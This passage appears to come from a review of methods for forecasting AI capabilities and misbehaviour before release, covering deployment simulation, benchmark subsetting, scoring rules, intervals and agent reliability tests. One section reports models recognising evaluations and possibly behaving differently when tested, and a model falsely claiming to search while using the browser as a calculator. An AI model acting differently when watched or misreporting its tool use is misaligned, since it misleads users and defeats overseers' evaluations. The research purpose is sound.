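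Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) followed most of these rules in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, in 20 categories such as harassment and deceiving users about its use of tools. They took real conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. A separate grader model counted the misbehaviour in these replies, and its count became the forecast. After the release, the same grader counted misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's replies to real users.

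The group compared its simulation forecast with two alternatives. One assumed that GPT-5.2's rates would not change. The other used GPT-5.4's results on difficult prompts, which had caused earlier models to misbehave. The group registered its first forecast in March 2026, before the release, and a second in April, after improving the simulation but before looking at the outcomes. It later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the comparison forecasts. The table gives the p-value at each stage, which is the probability of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the simulation were no better than the alternative.

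| Version | Against unchanged rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Small changes to the method and data moved the p-value for the second comparison across the usual threshold of 0.05 and almost back again. Williams and colleagues do not treat the final value as confirmation, because they had seen the outcomes by then.

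The simplest alternative to the simulation, assuming that rates would stay the same, was the hardest to beat. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but this advantage is less useful because forecasters don't know beforehand which rates will change.

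Across three releases, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a forecast of no change would probably correlate well too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

### Holding out later models and whole families

If forecasters hold out models at random to test a method, close relatives of those models usually remain in the data used to fit it. The method may then predict a held-out model well only because the data include the next larger model in the same family. A stricter test holds out whole families and every model released after a chosen date.

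In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared ways of estimating a model's full benchmark score from a small part of the benchmark, and found that the best method depended on which models they tested. Some methods learn from earlier models which questions to use, while the simplest picks questions at random. On 44 text benchmarks, the best learned method had an average error of 3.23 percentage points, compared with 3.47 for random choice. When they fitted the methods to older models and tested them on newer ones, random choice did better, with an error of 2.01 points compared with 2.15. The learned methods also did worse than random choice on new model families and on models much stronger or weaker than those used for fitting.

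*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found the same pattern when it fitted methods to weaker models and tested them on the top 30%. All but one did worse than random choice, and that one was not clearly better. Both studies estimate current scores instead of forecasting future ones, but they show that a method that beats others in an ordinary test can do worse than them when the models change.

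Past results can still help if the method relies on them less. Ling and colleagues propose drawing 128 random subsets of questions and keeping the one on which five known models score closest to their averages on a larger pool. This method had the lowest average error in all their tests with changed models.

### Scoring probabilities

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they believe. One example is the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of probability forecasts, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of success scores 0.04 if the system succeeds and 0.64 if it fails.

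Logarithmic loss, or log loss, is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The next table compares both rules with absolute error, which is not proper, for a task that a system solves 70% of the time.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
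| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |

Absolute error rewards a forecaster for claiming certainty, whereas the other two rules favour the true figure of 70%.

The Brier score works well for ordinary success rates but poorly for rare failures. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%. A forecast of 1% is ten times too high, and a forecast of 0.01% is ten times too low. The Brier score penalises the high forecast 100 times as much as the low one, although the low one is more dangerous. Log loss penalises the high forecast only about 5 times as much. Williams and colleagues mostly reported how many times too high or too low a forecast was. That measure is poorly suited to statistical tests, so they used log loss for their main tests.

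### Reporting intervals

A forecast should come with an interval, and a backtest should check how often such intervals contain the result. If a method's 80% intervals contain only half of the results, they are too narrow, even if its central forecasts are good.

The backtest's own results also need an interval, and this is easy to make too narrow. A set of questions that happens to be easy is usually easy for every model, so testing more models does not average the error away. Ling and colleagues derive a formula for this shared error. For a small subset of a large benchmark, it is roughly

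shared error = (σ/√k) × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

where k is the number of questions, M is the number of models, σ is the spread of scores on single questions, and ρ is the correlation between models. With 100 questions, a σ of 0.5 and a ρ of 0.4, the shared error is 5.0 points for one model, 3.4 for ten and 3.2 for any very large number. Forecasters should therefore calculate intervals by resampling questions and model families as well as single answers.

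### The methods compared

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Cost | Main condition | Warning sign | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark extrapolation | What will a new model score? | Published scores | Low | New models combine abilities as older ones did | New models keep beating the curve | Ruan and colleagues' published forecasts matched results for 20 newer models |
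| Pairwise judging of transcripts | How strong is a model that solves every item? | Transcripts, preferably with reasoning | $55 to $105 per half-year of models | Reference models are recent and trained in a similar way | A new training method | About a fifth of the baseline's error for 16 models |
| Demand ratings | Which new tasks will a system fail? | Answers to rated questions | Moderate | The scales cover what makes the tasks hard | Tasks with equal ratings have unequal success rates | Better than a fine-tuned assessor on new benchmarks |
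| Success curve over task length | How long a task can a system finish? | Repeated runs on tasks with human times | High | Success falls with length as the curve assumes | Other reasonable curves give different horizons | 50% horizons changed by at most 35% between curves |
| Extreme-value forecast | How likely is a rare failure? | Many responses or token probabilities | High | Later queries come from the same source | A new kind of query appears | Within a factor of ten in 72% of main tests |
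| Deployment simulation | How often will users meet a known failure? | Recent real conversations | High | The simulation matches real use | A model's replayed behaviour differs from its real behaviour | Closer than difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories |
| Confidence or correctness probe | Is this answer likely to be wrong? | Token probabilities or internal states | Low | Inputs resemble familiar ones | Predictions worsen when the format changes | AUC-ROC up to 0.955 on familiar prompts |
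| Counterfactual simulation | Is this answer wrong, even on an unfamiliar input? | Weights and a known mechanism | High setup cost, then about 20 runs per answer | The model still uses that mechanism | Swaps stop having the expected effect | Best in 8 of 10 changed conditions |
| Attention patterns or circuits | Which rule will a model follow on new inputs? | Weights of many similar models | High | New models come from the same population | A change in architecture or training | AUC-ROC of 0.85 for Li and colleagues' bracket models |

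Each row covers a different question, so the method with the strongest number is not necessarily the best. A company choosing between models it can access only through an interface would start with the methods in the first three rows. A developer worried about a format that its tests never covered has reason to do the extra work of a mechanistic measure.

### Mechanistic and benchmark-based forecasts on the same target

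No published study seems to have compared a mechanistic forecast with benchmark extrapolation for the same language models and the same target. Banerjee and colleagues came closest. They studied image classifiers and ranked them better using circuits than using ordinary accuracy, but they used the raw accuracy scores and didn't fit a forecast to them.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked models whether they would answer questions correctly. It compared how well a model's own confidence, the average confidence of 20 models, and simple outside classifiers predicted whether that model was correct. In all but one configuration, at least one of the classifiers predicted correctness better than the model's own confidence did. None of these predictors used the models' internal states.

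*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition that provides part of the missing test. Entrants receive a hard mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still succeed on changed versions. In early trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on internal states was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on confidence during the reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 points. The planned baselines include no forecast from benchmark scores, and the final test uses kinds of model that entrants have already seen.

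A fuller experiment could use 40 open models from eight families. Researchers would fit every method to the older models in six families, then forecast the results of later models from the other two. The target would be success on 2,000 questions, half of them familiar questions in a new format and half of them harder ones. Before anyone ran the later models on these questions, the researchers would freeze four forecasts:

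- **Baseline:** the model's average success rate on familiar questions.
- **Scores:** the model's ability, estimated from other benchmarks, combined with each question's difficulty for the older models.
- **Internals:** a probe or causal feature found on familiar questions.
- **Combined:** scores and internals together.

The most useful comparison would be between the combined forecast and the forecast from scores alone, because it would show whether the model's internals improve the forecast. Counterfactual simulation needs the model's answer, so it should be compared only with methods that also use it, such as output confidence. The earlier results suggest that internals would help more with new formats than with harder questions.

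### Checking the conditions

#### New systems resemble the old ones

A forecaster can hide some of a new system's known scores and predict them from the rest. Large errors, or strong disagreement between methods, suggest that the system doesn't fit the pattern of earlier systems. This check matters most after a change in training, since the judges of transcripts badly underestimated the first reasoning models. The check may still miss a change that affects only the target task.

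#### The tests are not saturated

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* measures how much information a table of results still holds. For a model with success rate p, the information is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 at a 50% success rate, 0.36 at 90% and 0.04 at 99%. The paper recommends an average of at least 0.3 over the models. If every model scored 92%, the average would be just too low, at 0.29. The same calculation over the questions shows whether too many of them are trivial or impossible.

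*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes the Wright map, a chart that places models and questions on the same scale. If a quick look at the chart shows most of the questions far below the models, the test is too easy.

#### Difficulty lies on one scale

If one scale of difficulty fits the data, stronger models should rarely fail questions that weaker ones solve. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* counts how often the weaker of two models does better on the same question, and how often a single model does better on the harder of two questions. The paper suggests a limit of 30% for each.

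A saturated test can pass this check simply because models that solve every item produce no reversals. Forecasters should therefore first check how much information the test provides. They should also count reversals within each subject, because the overall rate can be low even when the usual order of models doesn't hold in one subject.

#### The mechanism persists

A feature can have one meaning in familiar data and another elsewhere. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. In that text, a neuron that responds to doctors would look exactly like one that responds to men. Only new sentences, such as one about a female doctor, can show which it is.

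A forecaster should therefore collect a small set of labelled inputs from the new setting, predict what a swap or other intervention will do, and then test the prediction. Lee and colleagues judge four families of interpretability methods by whether claims based on them are testable, reproducible and predictive, and conclude that none yet meets all three standards. They rate attention patterns as failing all three, a harsher judgement than results on the small bracket models would suggest.

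#### The system behaves in tests as in use

Models can often recognise a test. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 sort its transcripts into tests and real use. The copies labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. They could usually recognise a test by its format, such as exam-style questions.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, a forecast based on the test can be wrong in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that the model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences.

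Evidence is mixed on how often models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which compliance changed by more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another that found limited effects when models said they were being tested. It also cites evidence that models react more to safety tests than to capability tests. Test awareness is therefore probably a bigger problem for forecasts of misconduct than for forecasts of ability, unless a model hides what it can do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and found that recognising a test depended mainly on whether developers had trained the model to follow instructions, and much less on its size.

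Developers can compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this check and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Comparing the model's behaviour in the two settings is more informative. OpenAI's simulation makes this easier because it starts from real conversations, and its rates of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

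Tests of agents are harder to make realistic because an agent's tools respond to what it does. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools. When the model had only basic information, a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the model had access to the original run, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

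Behaviour can also differ for reasons unrelated to test awareness. The simulation's largest error was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while claiming to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the group replayed GPT-5.4's real conversations through the simulation. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from the simulated environment rather than from a change in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

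### A decision about day-long tasks

Suppose a company needs an agent to succeed at 95% of tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. In tests like METR's, the agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.8.

Benchmark scores can help the company choose this agent over weaker ones, but they don't measure success on the company's eight-hour tasks. The success curve implies roughly a 64% chance of success on a random task of this length. The agent's 95% horizon is only about 24 minutes, but this figure depends heavily on the curve's slope. With the same slope, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 318 hours to reach 95% on eight-hour tasks. The company should therefore not give the agent general permission to do day-long work.

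Some kinds of day-long task may still be safe enough. Evaluators can use demand ratings to find work that is long but undemanding, such as making the same simple change in hundreds of files. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar policy, in which a team uses language models only when the team predicts a correct result. Transcripts can then show whether the agent checks its work, and repeated runs can show whether it succeeds consistently on the same tasks. A probe might flag doubtful runs for a person to review, although the experiments so far involve much shorter work.

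This evidence can narrow the choice to one kind of task, but it doesn't establish 95% reliability. To establish that, the company has to run the agent on such tasks in the harness it will use at work.

#### The number of runs

If the agent's true success rate were 95%, it would pass n independent runs in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability first falls below 5% at 59 runs, so if all 59 succeed, the company can claim at least 95% reliability with 95% confidence. Claiming at least 99% reliability with the same confidence takes 299 successful runs. Any failure increases the number of runs needed.

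| Failures allowed | Runs needed to support 95% | Runs needed to support 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The shortest test, 59 runs without a failure, is hard to pass even for an agent with a true success rate of 99%. That agent has only a 55% chance of passing it, but an 87% chance of passing a test that allows two failures in 124 runs. The company must choose the test before it starts. If it starts again after each failed test, an agent with a true success rate of exactly 95% has a 22% chance of passing at least one of five 59-run tests, compared with 5% for a single test.

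#### Correlated runs

These numbers assume that every run is an independent trial. Suppose the company saves effort by running 12 tasks five times each. All 60 runs succeed, but results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. A standard approximation for the effective number of runs is

60 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 20

Twenty successes support a reliability of only about 86%. If the five runs of each task always agreed, the company would effectively have 12 results, which support about 78%. Runs of different tasks can also succeed for a shared reason, such as a server or website that happened to work well that week. Using 59 different tasks and spreading the runs over time reduce both problems.

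Repeating one task 59 times is useful if the company will use the agent only for that task, with the same inputs and tools. It provides little evidence about other tasks.

#### Unrepresentative tasks

More test runs can't correct a poor choice of tasks. Suppose one real task in ten is of a kind the test left out, and the agent completes half of those. Even if it completes all the other tasks, its overall success rate is only 95%. If it completes 95% of them, the overall rate is 90.5%. Barnett and Thiergart point out more generally that test results support statistical predictions only for tasks drawn from the same set as the test tasks.

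The company can avoid much of this problem by drawing its test tasks at random from real requests. In a supervised trial, the agent would do the work and a person would check every result before anyone used it. Checking 59 day-long tasks could take weeks of expert time, and 299 could take months. The company would also have to repeat the trial after a change to the model, the tools or the kind of request, because the earlier results would come from a different system or different work.
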